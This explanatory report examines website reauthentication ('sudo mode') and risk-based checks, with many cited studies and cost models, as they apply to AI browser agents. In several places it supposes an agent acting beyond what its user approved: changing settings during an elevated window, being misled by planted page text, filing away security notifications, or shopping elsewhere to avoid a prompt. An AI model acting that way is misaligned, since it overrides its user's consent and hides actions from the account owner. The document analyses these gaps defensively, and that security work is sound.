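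People are likely to start an agent while they are already working in the account, which is also when they are likely to have entered a password. In the GitHub example, the developer gave the proof for a task of their own before the agent started. The developer never saw a prompt for the webhook, the token or the invitation, and might not have known that the session was still elevated.

The agent can also get elevated access by asking its user for it. Suppose the shop in the tidying example has a sudo mode like GitHub's, and the agent wants to correct an old phone number. The shop asks for the password, so the agent calls its user over, and the user checks the number, types the password and leaves. The user agreed only to the phone number change, but for the next two hours the agent can also change the email address, whether by mistake, because text on a page misled it, or because it was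 waiting for the chance. With its sudo window open, a site would have been as vulnerable to the planted note in Hossen's experiments as the unprotected test site was.

Unix sudo can deal with the similar problem of a script in the user's terminal by matching the record to the parent process. A website can't do this because it receives only the cookie. Web sudo mode also applies more broadly than Unix sudo, which keeps a separate record for each terminal by default. Tabs in one browser profile normally share cookies, so an agent in a second tab has the elevation that the user obtained in the first.

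The user can restore some of the separation by giving the agent a separate browser profile with its own login. This creates two sessions, much like opening a second terminal, and a password entered in the user's profile elevates only the user's session. A proof that the user gives inside the agent's profile still elevates the agent's session. The separate profile also loses some of the convenience that leads people to run agents in their everyday browser.

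An agent can also gain access during the window that lasts after it closes. The version of GitHub's *Sudo mode* for companies that run GitHub on their own servers treats actions such as adding an SSH key as sensitive because each could give a new person or system access to the account. The token that the agent created at 12:40 still works after the elevation ends at 16:30, until it expires or someone revokes it. Redmine asks for the password before it displays a user's API key, a string that lets programs act for the user, but anyone who has seen the key can keep using it. A shorter window gives an agent less time to obtain such access, but doesn't affect how long the agent, or anyone it gives the key to, can use it.

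### Accounts with no password to ask for

Sudo mode works only if the site has a credential to check. Many companies use GitHub through Enterprise Managed Users, which lets a company create and control its employees' accounts. GitHub's *Configuring OIDC for Enterprise Managed Users* explains that the company's own login provider authenticates all of these users. Employees therefore have no password or second factor on GitHub, so GitHub had nothing to check at a sudo prompt.

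GitHub dealt with this by turning sudo mode off for them. Its 2023 announcement, *Sudo mode now applies to the administrator account*, acknowledged that managed users could take sensitive actions "without being asked for a credential". GitHub began prompting only the one administrator account that each company uses to set up the scheme, which does have credentials on GitHub. According to the current documentation, this is still the only account in such a company that receives sudo prompts. Self-hosted GitHub servers have a similar gap when users log in through an external system such as SAML, a common protocol for company logins.

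So if the developer in the example had a managed account, the three actions would need no proof at any time. The company may well require a security key and an approved laptop at login, but those checks happen before the agent starts. Inside the session, the agent would face fewer checkpoints than in a hobbyist's personal account.

A later measure closed part of the gap by making stolen cookies harder to use, but it doesn't address agents. GitHub's *EMU OIDC CAP support is now enhanced to protect web sessions* (2024) extended a network check to managed users' browser sessions. The check had previously covered only access with a token or an SSH key. When a user's network address changes, GitHub can test the new address against the rules the employer has set at its login provider. Someone who replays a stolen cookie from an address the rules don't allow should fail the test. An agent in the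 employee's browser has the same address as the employee, and the check doesn't prompt the user to confirm anything.

GitHub's Proof of Presence comes closer to a real checkpoint. This optional extension of sudo mode for enterprises is in public preview for companies whose login provider is Microsoft Entra ID. Their users have no GitHub password to re-enter, so when one attempts a protected action, GitHub sends the user to the company's login provider to authenticate again. After completing the login, including any multi-factor step the company requires, the user returns to GitHub to finish the action.

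How much this would constrain an agent depends on whether the provider demands fresh proof, as GitHub's instructions require, or silently confirms the existing login, and on how many actions one proof covers. GitHub says the user must complete the step before "the action" can proceed, which might mean a new proof each time. But it also presents the feature as an extension of sudo mode. If the usual two-hour window follows, the agent can act during it, just as it could after the user entered a password. Proof of Presence would then show that an employee was there for the first action, and the agent could perform the rest after the employee had left.

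## Which actions websites gate

A sudo mode affects an agent only when the agent attempts an action the site has gated. GitHub publishes a list of these actions. For other sites, much of the evidence comes from researchers who created accounts, tried to change settings and recorded whether the site required more proof of identity. They mainly tested settings that a thief would use to take over an account, such as the password and the email address. Each of these settings had a checkpoint on some sites and none on others. Evidence about ordinary actions, such as sending a message or buying something, is more limited, but it suggests that most sites require only a logged-in session for them.

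### Changing the password

For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2026) created accounts on 111 top-ranked websites between September 2024 and February 2025. On each site, two researchers separately logged in with a fresh browser profile, looked for the password settings and changed the password. Each filled in the same form about what they saw, and they used screen recordings to settle disagreements, which occurred in about 2% of the password-change entries.

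Of the 111 sites, 96 had a form for changing the password. Of these, 80 required the current password, and 11 verified the user's identity before showing the form. Krause and colleagues don't report how many sites did both, but at least five had neither check. However, the researchers had only just logged in, and some sites may have accepted that login as recent proof of identity. Those sites could still prompt an agent that tried to change the password hours later.

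The other 15 sites emailed the user a reset link instead of offering a form, and the tidying agent could open that link in the user's mailbox. Of the 109 sites where the researchers could reset a forgotten password, 51 then logged the user in automatically.

Even on the 80 sites that require the current password, protection against an agent depends on whether the browser fills the password in. Password managers do this most reliably when the page's code labels each field by its purpose. Only 15 of the 111 sites correctly labelled the fields for changing a password. Krause and colleagues recommend better support for autofill to make weak or stolen passwords easier to replace. That seems right on balance, but it would also help an agent get past the current-password field.

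In 2014, the password manager Dashlane introduced a one-click password changer, in effect a narrow browser agent. Dashlane first ran it from its own servers, which triggered extra login checks at some sites, and moved it to users' devices in 2021. It withdrew the feature the following year because the tool kept breaking when sites redesigned their forms. The obstacle was mostly the variety of web pages, which matters much less to an AI agent that can read an unfamiliar form. Only five of the 96 sites with a password-change form required a CAPTCHA, the one check in the study aimed specifically at software.

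A badly placed checkpoint can also block the account's owner. One site asked for the current password only after the researchers had entered and confirmed the new one. By then their password manager had replaced the old password with the new one, so they couldn't complete the change and had to reset the password to get back in.

After a change, 62 of the 96 sites sent a notification. This helps a user whose account a stranger has hijacked. In the tidying example, though, the notification would arrive in the mailbox that the agent is sorting, and the agent might file it away before the user saw it.

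Only eight sites announced that they would log out all devices, and another 12 announced that they would end some sessions but not the current one. This matters to a user who is away from the computer, notices that the agent is doing damage, and changes the password from a phone to cut it off. More sites may end old sessions without telling the user. Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, measured this directly on a smaller set of services. At Adobe, GitHub and LinkedIn, a password reset ended the session on another device within five minutes, while at Samsung it took up to an hour. After the user revoked the passkey that had opened the session, all four services left the session open for more than an hour.

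For their password study, Krause and colleagues had to exclude 291 of the 402 highest-ranked websites, including those that charged for an account, required a contract or a passport upload, or banned the test account. Those criteria probably rule out most banks. The researchers also left optional two-factor authentication off, so a site that requires a code from users who have turned it on would look less protected in the results than it is for those users.

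### Email addresses, second factors and passkeys

A password checkpoint does little good if anyone in the session can change the account's email address without entering the password. In *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (2018), Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues tested email changes on 29 websites that accepted Facebook logins. Fifteen let the user change the address without a password, and seven required one. Five didn't allow the address to be changed, and two didn't support passwords.

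Fifteen of 29 is probably too high a figure for accounts in general. On 25 of the sites, setting a password was optional for users who signed in through Facebook, so many of these accounts had no password to ask for. The sites could have sent the user back to Facebook for a fresh login instead, as OpenID Connect allows. The consequences were still serious, because six of the 15 sites then let the researchers set a new password immediately and the other nine sent a reset link to the new address. The figures are also eight years old, so they are a poor guide to the current rate.

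Changing second-factor settings is another way to take control of an account. An agent could add a phone number that the user doesn't control or, more innocently, turn off the second factor because its prompts keep interrupting a task. *A Systematic Study of the Consistency of Two-Factor Authentication User Journeys* (2022) covers 85 popular sites in 26 categories. A slim majority required users to verify their identity before changing these settings. The researchers measured the split with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all sites do the same and 1 if they split evenly. The entropy for this check was 0.99, which corresponds to 47 or 48 of the 85 sites.

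When the researchers grouped sites by overall similarity, they found one cluster of 30 in which almost no site had either verification or notification of changed settings. The cluster included Facebook, Instagram and the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, though any one of them could be an exception. On a site with neither measure, a user might discover that the second factor was off only by noticing that the next login didn't ask for it.

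Adding a passkey also gives lasting access, because whoever holds the passkey can log in without the password. Daffalla and colleagues tested whether an abusive partner, relative or coworker who gets into a victim's account once could keep access this way. They logged in from a second device and added their own passkey. This worked at ten services, six of which required no further proof: Adobe, eBay, GitHub, Intuit, Microsoft and Roblox. In a separate test of how passkeys are set up, CVS and Target also had no checkpoint, while PayPal did.

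The checkpoints that existed varied in strength. Amazon emailed a one-time code, which an agent with access to the mailbox could read. Google required the password, and LinkedIn required both the password and an emailed code. Creating a passkey normally also triggers a prompt from the device itself, so an agent might need a person present even on a site with no checkpoint.

eBay had the worst combination. It required no proof of identity and sent no notification when someone added a passkey, and it had no page that listed the account's passkeys. The only way the researchers found to remove one was to reset the password.

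The GitHub result is puzzling because GitHub requires proof before a user adds an SSH key, which serves much the same purpose. Perhaps the researchers had just logged in, and GitHub accepted the recent login as sufficient proof for sudo mode. The same might be true of Microsoft. If so, the test shows what someone can do immediately after logging in, and an agent that tried to add a passkey later in the day could still be asked for proof.

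*The State of Passkeys*, by Jannett, Mayer and colleagues, analysed a much larger set of 872 websites that support passkeys and found "major differences" in how these sites let users add or delete passkeys.

### What is on GitHub's list

GitHub describes its gated actions as those that can affect access to accounts and resources. They include changing an email address, creating tokens, deleting the account, authorizing a third-party application and changing someone's role in a team. GitHub also gates viewing recovery codes, which let a user log in after losing a second factor, so reading them is nearly as good as having the second factor.

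GitHub requires reauthentication before someone creates or modifies a ruleset, which is a set of conditions for changing code, such as approval by a second person. Changing the code itself isn't on GitHub's list of actions that require reauthentication. An agent told to get a delayed software release out would have to reauthenticate to remove an approval requirement. In a project with no such requirement, it could add faulty code without reauthenticating.

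GitHub's list doesn't mention reading private code, posting comments, editing files or deleting a repository either. GitHub introduces the list with "including but not limited to", so it may also gate actions that the list omits. It is very unlikely to ask for a password before every comment. It's harder to guess whether GitHub gates deleting a repository, because deletion can destroy years of work and removes everyone's access to the repository.

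### Messages, orders and a tip for the driver

Ghasemisharif and colleagues come closest to testing ordinary actions. For this part of their study, they created accounts through Facebook on 95 services (the 29 websites and 66 iPhone apps) and used them normally. Then they acted as a thief who had stolen the user's Facebook cookie but didn't know the password. They used the cookie to log in to each service and tried actions such as reading old messages, sending new ones, viewing past orders and placing new ones.

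In most cases, the thief could do everything the user could. Only three services required a new Facebook login before letting the thief in, and the researchers found a way around one of those. With only the cookie, they could follow an Uber passenger's trip in real time. After one trip ended, they tipped the driver from the thief's device, which showed that the thief could also spend the passenger's money.

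Kayak, a travel booking site, was one of the few sites that required reauthentication for some parts of the account but not others. A thief with the cookie could see bookings and trips, but needed the Facebook password to see payment information, change email settings or add a traveller. The Guardian also protected its settings page with the Facebook password, but anyone in the session could create a separate Guardian password without reauthenticating and use it to open the settings, an instance of the closure problem.

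The thief in these tests was on a different device from the user, which gave services more reason for suspicion than an agent in the user's own browser would. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence about agents, at least for the services as they were in 2018. But the thief had to log in to each service, and a service with a recent-login rule might have counted that login as fresh proof. An agent in a week-old session wouldn't have this advantage.

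None of these studies measured how often sites gate each ordinary action. Ghasemisharif and colleagues describe the thief's overall level of access but give no rates for individual actions, so their results don't show what proportion of sites lets someone buy with a saved card. The studies of passwords, second factors and passkeys covered only security settings and didn't test deleting files, deleting an account or exporting all of its data.

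A checkpoint on data export may protect less against an agent than against a thief. It slows down a thief who has ten minutes at someone else's computer and would otherwise leave with a complete archive. An agent that can open every message in the mailbox can collect much of the same information without the export button, though it takes longer.

When an action has no checkpoint, the user has to find out about it afterwards. Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, tested 100 popular services between May 2024 and July 2025 and found that 29 had no log or notification of account access. Another ten gave either no details or only times, which might not reveal that a second device had used the account. The more informative logs are designed to expose an unfamiliar device or location, but an agent in the user's browser shares the user's own device and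 location. A log of each action would be more useful, but the user would still have to remember which actions were their own.

### An inventory

The table below combines GitHub's list with the results for other sites. "Gated" means GitHub requires proof unless sudo mode is already active. "Sometimes" means only some of the tested sites had a checkpoint. "Unsettled" means GitHub's list doesn't mention the action, and "not tested" means none of the studies covered it.

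| Action | GitHub's list | Tests on other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Change the email address | gated | sometimes (7 of the 22 sites that had passwords and allowed a change, in 2018) |
| Change the password | unsettled | sometimes (80 of 96 sites required the current one) |
| Change second-factor settings | gated for organizations, unsettled for one's own account | sometimes (47 or 48 of 85 sites) |
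| Add a passkey | unsettled | sometimes (Amazon, Google, LinkedIn and PayPal, but not Adobe, eBay, Intuit or Microsoft) |
| Authorize an outside application | gated | not tested |
| Delete the account | gated | not tested |
| See saved payment details | unsettled | sometimes (Kayak required a password, in 2018) |
| Export all data | unsettled | not tested |
| Delete files or a repository | unsettled | not tested |
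| Read and send messages | unsettled | ungated on most services, in 2018 |
| Spend money with a saved payment method | unsettled | ungated for a tip on Uber in 2018; no overall count |

No action in the right-hand column was gated on every site tested. Users therefore can't assume that an action gated on one site will be gated on another, and neither can companies that build agents and hope sites will stop those agents at dangerous steps.

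### Control of the account and use of it

Judging by the inventory, websites seem to gate actions that affect who can get into an account later, such as changing a password, recovery address or token, more often than ordinary uses of the account, such as writing to people or ordering things. GitHub's list fits this pattern well, and so does Kayak's division between bookings and email settings.

A checkpoint is likely to protect something related to control of the account, but an action that affects control may well have no checkpoint. Fifteen of the 29 sites in the Facebook study let any session change the recovery email address, which left both control and use of the account unprotected. Nearly half of the 85 sites in the two-factor study had no checkpoint on the second-factor settings.

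The pattern may also partly reflect what researchers chose to measure. They were studying account takeover, so they looked for checkpoints on the settings that make a takeover permanent. Even if many shops asked for a password before a large order, none of the larger surveys here would have recorded it. The Facebook study is the best check on this bias because it examined both kinds of action on the same sites. Its results support the pattern, but only for services that accepted Facebook logins in 2018.

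The two-factor study excluded almost all banking and government sites because the researchers couldn't create accounts there. Banks are the most important omission, because European law requires them to authenticate the payer for most online transfers, even though sending money is an ordinary use of a bank account. The pattern therefore describes shops, mail providers and social networks much better than it describes banks.

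Some actions, such as mail forwarding and GitHub's webhooks, are hard to classify because they look like conveniences but can keep sending information out of the account after the session ends. GitHub requires users to reauthenticate even to view a webhook, whereas Google issues extra challenges depending on whether an attempt looks risky.

Checkpoints on taking control of an account protect better against thieves than against an agent's mistakes. A thief with a stolen cookie may lose access when the session ends, so the thief often tries to take control of the account next, and a checkpoint there limits the damage. An agent that makes an honest mistake has no need to take control. In OpenAI's trial, the errors that were harder to reverse included emailing the wrong person and removing labels in bulk. Both are ordinary uses of a mailbox, so a checkpoint on changing the password or recovery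 address would not have interrupted them.

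## Why most actions have no checkpoint

A checkpoint interrupts everyone who performs the action, and nearly all of them are account owners doing what they intend. A site that adds one slightly inconveniences these owners every time to prevent a large loss on the rare occasion when the action is illegitimate. This trade-off partly explains why sites require checkpoints more often for actions that affect control of an account than for ordinary use. Agents may change the trade-off by altering how disruptive checkpoints are or how often illegitimate actions occur.

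### A break-even rule

A checkpoint pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *c* + *a* × *v*

The left side is the average loss the checkpoint prevents per action, where *p* is the chance that the action is illegitimate, *L* is the loss if an illegitimate action goes through, and *s* is the share of illegitimate actions the checkpoint stops. The right side is the average loss the checkpoint causes per action, where *c* is the value of the user's time it takes up, *a* is the chance that a legitimate user gives up, and *v* is the value of a completed action.

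The table applies the rule to two actions. All the numbers are invented and exclude the value of the user's time. For both actions, 2% of legitimate users give up at the checkpoint and a completed action is worth $5, so the checkpoint costs an average of $0.10 each time.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *s* | Loss prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1 in 20,000 | $200 | 0.8 | $0.008 | $0.10 |
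| Email change | 1 in 500 | $500 | 0.8 | $0.80 | $0.10 |

The checkpoint saves eight times what it costs on the email change, but costs more than 12 times what it saves on the purchase. It would break even on the purchase only if one purchase in 1,600 were fraudulent. Counting the user's time wouldn't change either result, since ten seconds at $18 an hour adds only five cents.

A high price justifies a checkpoint only if thieves prefer expensive goods, so that *p* rises too. The price alone isn't enough, because the shop also earns more from a large order. With the same *p*, a loss of $2,500 would bring the benefit of a checkpoint up to $0.10. But if the $5 is a margin of 2.5%, the margin on a $2,500 order is $62.50, and a 2% chance of losing it costs the shop $1.25.

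The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. A shop bears the full loss from an abandoned sale, but if a stranger reads someone's messages, most of the harm falls on the user and the people who wrote to them. A site that counts only its own losses will use a smaller *L* and build fewer checkpoints than its users would choose. Requiring companies to refund fraud losses shifts some of the loss back to the companies.

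### Fraud rates, and what authentication stops

Real values of *p* are easiest to find for card payments, because regulators collect them. Many online card payments in Europe require strong customer authentication, meaning two factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. Shops usually request it through 3-D Secure, a protocol that lets the cardholder's bank check the payer during checkout.

According to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from France's payment security observatory, the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, fraud made up 0.066% of the value of domestic online card payments in 2025. At that rate, the expected fraud on a $200 purchase is about 13 cents, and a checkpoint that stopped 80% of it would save between 10 and 11 cents. That is almost exactly the invented cost of $0.10, so the checkpoint's net benefit is much closer to zero than the table suggests.

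The true figure for a purchase inside a logged-in session is probably lower, because most French card fraud uses stolen card numbers, which a thief can type in at any shop. But the 0.066% includes only the fraud that got past existing protections, and *p* would be higher without them.

It's hard to measure *s* by comparing payments with and without a checkpoint. In the same data, the fraud rate within 3-D Secure was 0.06% for strongly authenticated payments and 0.03% for exempt ones. The authenticated payments had more fraud because exemptions go to the payments that look safest, which leaves the riskier ones to authenticate. Outside 3-D Secure, payments without strong authentication had a fraud rate of 0.13%.

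Comparisons over time are somewhat better. Banco de España's *The implementation of strong authentication in card-based e-commerce* reports that fraud rates fell by around 50% for the banks that issue cards and 40% for the firms that process payments for merchants. Other fraud controls may have improved during the same period, so authentication might not account for the whole drop. But even if *s* were only 0.4, the email checkpoint would still save $0.40 for every $0.10 it costs.

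A checkpoint protects less when a fraudster persuades the account holder to pass it. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), which announces findings by two European authorities, says strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but manipulation of payers is rising. In France, this kind of fraud reached €516 million in 2025, and its share of all payment fraud rose from 21.6% in 2021 to 41.6%. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement estimates it by adding up all fraud on strongly authenticated card payments and online banking transfers, so the total may include some cases in which someone passed or bypassed the checkpoint without deceiving the payer.

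### How many people give up

Nearly all the figures for *a* come from businesses with a stake in the answer. In April 2021, retailers' groups complained to the European Banking Authority about the new payment rules. Their letter, EuroCommerce's *Measuring the impact on Strong Customer Authentication in Europe* (2021), estimated that 31% of transactions were failing, compared with 2–5% before. Four months later, the payments consultancy CMSPI put the figure at 26%, according to Rolfe's *EU failure average of 26% leads to e-commerce losses of €82 billion*. These rates include payments that banks declined, so the share of shoppers who gave up was lower.

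In a better test, which began in September 2019, Microsoft sent a small random sample of its European customers' payments for authentication. Jordaan's *Microsoft SCA Testing Results* reports that many of the customers whose banks challenged them abandoned the purchase, and that few challenges succeeded. Because the sample was random, Microsoft hadn't picked out unusually risky payments. But many banks weren't ready for the new system, and Microsoft was using the results to argue for a delay in enforcement.

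An article from the rollout, PaymentsJournal's *Another Delay of PSD2 SCA Mandate Reflects the Complexities of eCommerce Authentication*, quoted abandonment rates of 14% in browsers and 25% in apps. At 14%, a checkpoint would cost $0.70 per action, and the one on the email change would save barely more than that. At 25%, it would cost $1.25, which is more than it would save.

Challenges seem to work better now, but they still lose a fair number of payments. Broadcom sells card authentication, and its *Arcot 2026 Payments Report* shows that 39.1% of payments were challenged in February 2026 and 79.5% of those challenges succeeded. So about one challenge in five failed, or 8% of all payments sent through 3-D Secure. Thieves must have caused some of the failures, but probably not most, since fraud rates are well below 1%.

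Design and habit also affect how many shoppers complete their purchases. Batra and Blujdea's *The conversion paradox* reports that French banks challenge payments about twice as often as banks in the rest of the European Economic Area, yet French shoppers still complete their purchases at a high rate. It attributes this to familiarity, since France adopted chip-and-PIN cards early. In Japan, which made 3-D Secure mandatory in April 2025, businesses had an average conversion rate of 93%, and 60% of transactions went through without a challenge. Batra and Blujdea work for Stripe, which sells payment optimization tools and benefits if merchants believe that good implementation solves the problem. Visa's *Minimising abandonment in Strong Customer Authentication* also attributes abandonment to poor design, and Visa has an interest in people using cards. Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026) says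 that the fashion retailer ASOS cut its challenges by 83% and kept failure and abandonment to 3%. Forter sells software that decides which payments to challenge.

On this evidence, the invented 2% looks too low for a card challenge. It may be about right, or even too high, for a settings change. A shopper can buy the same shoes elsewhere, but someone who needs to change the email address on an account has to do it on that site.

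Evidence on login prompts is thinner. *More Than Just Good Passwords?* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2020) notes that fewer than 10% of Google's active users had turned on two-factor login by January 2018, although Google had promoted it since 2011. In the paper's own experiment, 65 people performed seven tasks on a file-storage site, logging in for each one. One group had to enter an emailed code at every login. Two other groups needed a code only on a new device or in a new location, which meant twice for one group and once for the other, and a fourth group never needed one. Participants found occasional prompts more usable than constant ones and, for many types of site, about as secure. However, the study measured opinions, and people in a laboratory are much less likely to give up than customers at home.

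### Prompt fatigue

The rule treats each checkpoint separately, but seeing many prompts may change how people respond to all of them. The workarounds that NIST warns about reduce the rule's *s*.

Frequent password prompts could plausibly also train people to type their password into any password box, including one on a fake page, though this isn't the reason NIST gives. If so, a shop's password prompts can also harm other sites where the user has the same password.

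Fatigue strengthens the case against putting checkpoints on ordinary actions. Suppose a shop adds a checkpoint to every purchase, and its customers get so used to the prompt that the checkpoint on email changes stops 70% of bad attempts instead of 80%. The benefit of the email checkpoint then falls from $0.80 to $0.70 per change, on top of the money the purchase checkpoint already loses.

### Undo, refunds, delays and monitoring

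Other protections inconvenience legitimate users much less because they are needed only when something goes wrong. An undo button reduces *L*. If customers can cancel nine out of ten unwanted orders before the shop ships them, the loss that the purchase checkpoint prevents falls from $0.008 to less than $0.001. Refunds also protect the customer, but they shift the loss to the shop or bank. Notifications reduce *L* only if someone reads them in time to reverse the action.

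Delays help when an action is hard to reverse. French banks block or delay some cheque deposits, which stopped 41% of fraudulent deposits in 2025, worth €158 million, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement. A site could similarly wait a day before changing an account's recovery address. Most people would accept that delay but would object to waiting a day to send a message.

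Fraud monitoring lets a company act on the few attempts that look suspicious. Since May 2026, French payment firms have shared a file of accounts reported for fraud risk, which helps them spot risky transfers. A site can also make theft less likely. Google Workspace turned on device-bound sessions by default, which reduces *p* for stolen cookies without prompting the user.

A refund can reverse a purchase, but nothing can make a stranger forget a message or undo an email to the wrong person. The economic argument for omitting a checkpoint is therefore stronger for purchases than for reading and sending mail, even though sites tend to omit it for both.

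### The Linus Tech Tips takeover

In March 2023, thieves took over *Linus Tech Tips*, Linus Sebastian's YouTube technology channel. According to Neowin's *Linus Tech Tips YouTube channels were hacked*, an employee opened malware disguised as a PDF of sponsorship terms, and it copied the browser's cookies and saved passwords. The stolen session gave the thieves access without logging in or passing a second-factor check. They removed the channel's videos and put up two about cryptocurrency that featured Elon Musk.

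Sebastian argued afterwards that YouTube should require reauthentication before someone renames a channel, changes its stream key (the secret that lets software broadcast to it) or deletes many videos at once. Kaspersky's *Hacking YouTube channels with stolen cookies* reports his complaint that YouTube had not required a password or second-factor code to change the channel's name or profile picture, or to remove every video. In HotHardware's *Linus Tech Tips YouTube Channel Banned After Being Hijacked By Crypto Scammers*, Paul Hibbert, another creator whose channel had been hijacked, made the more serious claim that a thief with the cookies could change the account's two-factor settings without passing a two-factor check.

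The rule makes a strong case for more checkpoints here. Owners rarely rename a channel, few would give up over a password prompt, and the loss can be large. Shen (2021), in *Phishing campaign targets YouTube creators with cookie theft malware*, found hijacked channels on sale for between $3 and $4,000, depending on how many subscribers they had. If the loss equals the price, *s* is 0.8 and the checkpoint costs $0.10, the checkpoint pays for itself on a $4,000 channel when more than one rename in 32,000 is a hijacker's, and on a $3 channel only when more than one in 24 is. The price probably understates the loss, since it leaves out the owner's lost income and any money viewers send to the scammers.

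A password prompt might not have stopped the attackers in the Linus Tech Tips hack, because the malware had also taken saved passwords. A security key would have been much harder to get past. Aragon, in *Linus Tech Tips Hacked. Who's to Blame?*, thought that a prompt for either a password or a second factor would have stopped the attackers completely, which seems too strong. Aragon was also willing to allow livestreaming without a prompt. The attackers could then have promoted the cryptocurrency scam under the channel's real name, which might have made it more convincing.

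YouTube had some checkpoints before the takeover. Blog Tech Tips' *Verify its You YouTube Fix* (2021) describes a prompt that appeared when someone made "important changes" to a channel, though it wasn't clear what triggered it. In October 2021, Shen reported that YouTube had strengthened the process for transferring channels, and that Google was blocking some sensitive account actions and notifying the user. YouTube had also automatically recovered more than 99% of hijacked channels. Recovery relies on undoing a takeover instead of prompting the user to prevent it, and on average it may have worked well. But for a channel with millions of viewers, even a short takeover does a lot of damage before anyone can reverse it.

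It isn't clear how much has changed since. Google's *Secure your YouTube channel* now tells creators that they can use a passkey to verify their identity for "sensitive changes", but it doesn't specify which changes count. Google is much more specific about advertising accounts. *Use a passkey to complete sensitive actions* lists adding users and changing billing information among the actions that can require a passkey, and an advertiser without one can't complete them. A new passkey may also take up to seven days to work for these actions, which would stop a thief who adds one from using it immediately. Google probably accepts the extra inconvenience because someone who hijacks an advertising account can spend its owner's money directly.

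### What agents do to the numbers

With an agent, *p* has to include mistakes and prompt injection as well as theft. Mistakes alone may be much more common than theft, even if current agents make far fewer than the agent in OpenAI's early trial did.

Suppose one agent purchase in 1,000 is wrong (again an invented number). If the checkpoint stops 80% of these, it saves $0.16 per purchase, which is more than the $0.10 it costs. But a shop can't easily tell which purchases an agent made, so it needs one policy for all of them. If agents make a tenth of the purchases and the rest have the earlier rate of one in 20,000, the checkpoint saves only about $0.02 per purchase. Agents would have to make about 61% of all purchases for the checkpoint to save as much as it costs. The loss may also be smaller than $200, because a customer can often return a wrong item.

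The 80% is optimistic too, because a password prompt stops an agent's mistake only if the user notices the mistake before typing the password. If the prompt doesn't show the order, *s* could easily be 0.2, and the checkpoint wouldn't be worth having even if agents made every purchase.

Agents could raise or lower *a*. If the user is away, a prompt can stop the task for hours, and the agent might buy from another shop that doesn't ask. If the agent can read the emailed code or has the password, it will complete almost every checkpoint, so the shop loses few sales, but the checkpoint also stops very little. Changes that make a checkpoint easier for agents to pass tend to reduce both *a* and *s*.

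There is little data on any of this yet. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement has put the security of shopping through AI agents on its 2026–27 work programme. Device-bound sessions weaken the case for new checkpoints because they make session theft less likely. A shop that counts only its own losses could reasonably ask for less proof just as agents' mistakes become more common, because its customers would bear much of the cost.

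## Checks that appear only when something looks unusual

Risk-based authentication interrupts users less often by asking for extra proof only when an attempt looks unusual, such as when it comes from a new device or another country. It works fairly well against a remote attacker with a stolen password. But an agent in the user's own browser matches the user on most of the signals that would expose such an attacker.

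### From signals to a score

When someone logs in, the site records details that the browser and network reveal anyway. *Is This Really You?* (2020), a study of large online services, tested five: the network address, the browser's description of itself, the language, the login time and the display resolution. The researchers expected the address to count most because it is the hardest to fake.

The site compares these details with the account's earlier logins and calculates a risk score. It lets the user in if the score is below a lower threshold and may block the attempt if the score is above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, the site asks for further proof of identity, such as an emailed code. If the lower threshold is close to zero, everyone gets a prompt at every login, and if it is very high, nobody ever does.

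Freeman and colleagues published a formula for the score in 2016. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested it on a large service and think that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn probably use something similar. In simplified notation, the score is

*R* = (*g*₁ / *h*₁) × (*g*₂ / *h*₂) × … × (*t* / *f*)

Each signal has its own fraction, in which *g* is the share of all logins at the site that have the observed value and *h* is the share of this user's past logins that have it. In the last fraction, *t* is the chance that an attack targets this user, and *f* is the user's share of all logins. If the site treats all users as equally likely targets, *t* / *f* equals 1 for someone who logs in as often as the average user.

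The table applies the formula to such a user, with two signals and invented percentages. A value new to the user would put a zero in the denominator, so the example uses 1% instead.

| Login | Network provider (all logins / this user's) | Browser and system (all logins / this user's) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual laptop at home | 20% / 80% | 10% / 80% | 0.03 |
| Usual laptop in a café | 2% / 1% | 10% / 80% | 0.25 |
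| Unknown device elsewhere | 2% / 1% | 5% / 1% | 10 |

Suppose the site challenges scores above 1 and blocks scores above 100. It lets the laptop in without a prompt both at home and in the café, because one unfamiliar signal doesn't outweigh a familiar one. The unknown device scores 320 times as high as the laptop at home, so whoever is using it has to enter a code. If the device were also in a country that accounts for 20% of the site's logins but none of this user's, its score would rise to 200 and the site would block it.

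A match counts for more when few other people share the value. Hardly anyone else has the user's home network address, so a system that includes the full address scores the laptop at home much lower than 0.03.

A simpler method, described in *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), counts how many of the signals match an earlier login, but it is harder to tune. When Wiefling and colleagues tested it against attackers who had disguised their location, a tiny change to its threshold reduced the share of attackers it stopped from 96% to 53%.

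### A year of logins in Norway

Most measurements of risk-based authentication predate browser agents, so this report treats them as history, but they show which attackers it was built for. Wiefling and colleagues analyzed data on 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at the Norwegian telecom company Telenor, from February 2020 to February 2021. They replayed the legitimate logins to see how often each user would have seen a prompt, and simulated attackers who had the right password and imitated the victim to varying degrees.

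Of the identified attacks, 97% came from a different country than the victim's, which makes them easy to catch. Attackers who imitated the victim's location, device and browser were harder to catch. To stop 99% of them, the site would have had to prompt a typical user with 12 past logins about once every four logins. People who logged in weekly or less often would have seen a prompt almost every time.

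The hardest group to catch was behind 87 real account takeovers that Telenor's security team detected. These attackers might have had access to the victim's device or network, for instance through malware. The system could catch 78% of them by prompting the typical user at every sixth login, but to catch 90% it had to prompt at every login. An agent on the user's laptop most resembles these attackers.

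User studies from the same period mainly concern how people experience the prompts. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (Wiefling, Patil and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of prompt in a 2019 online experiment, with 451 participants in the final analysis. Each participant had to confirm a login using an email that contained a code in the body, a code in both the body and the subject line, or a link. The link made first-time users significantly more anxious than the codes did, but it was the safest against a fake login page, which can pass a typed code on to the real site.

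*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 208 online services in which more than 75% used no risk-based authentication.

### Scoring an action inside the session

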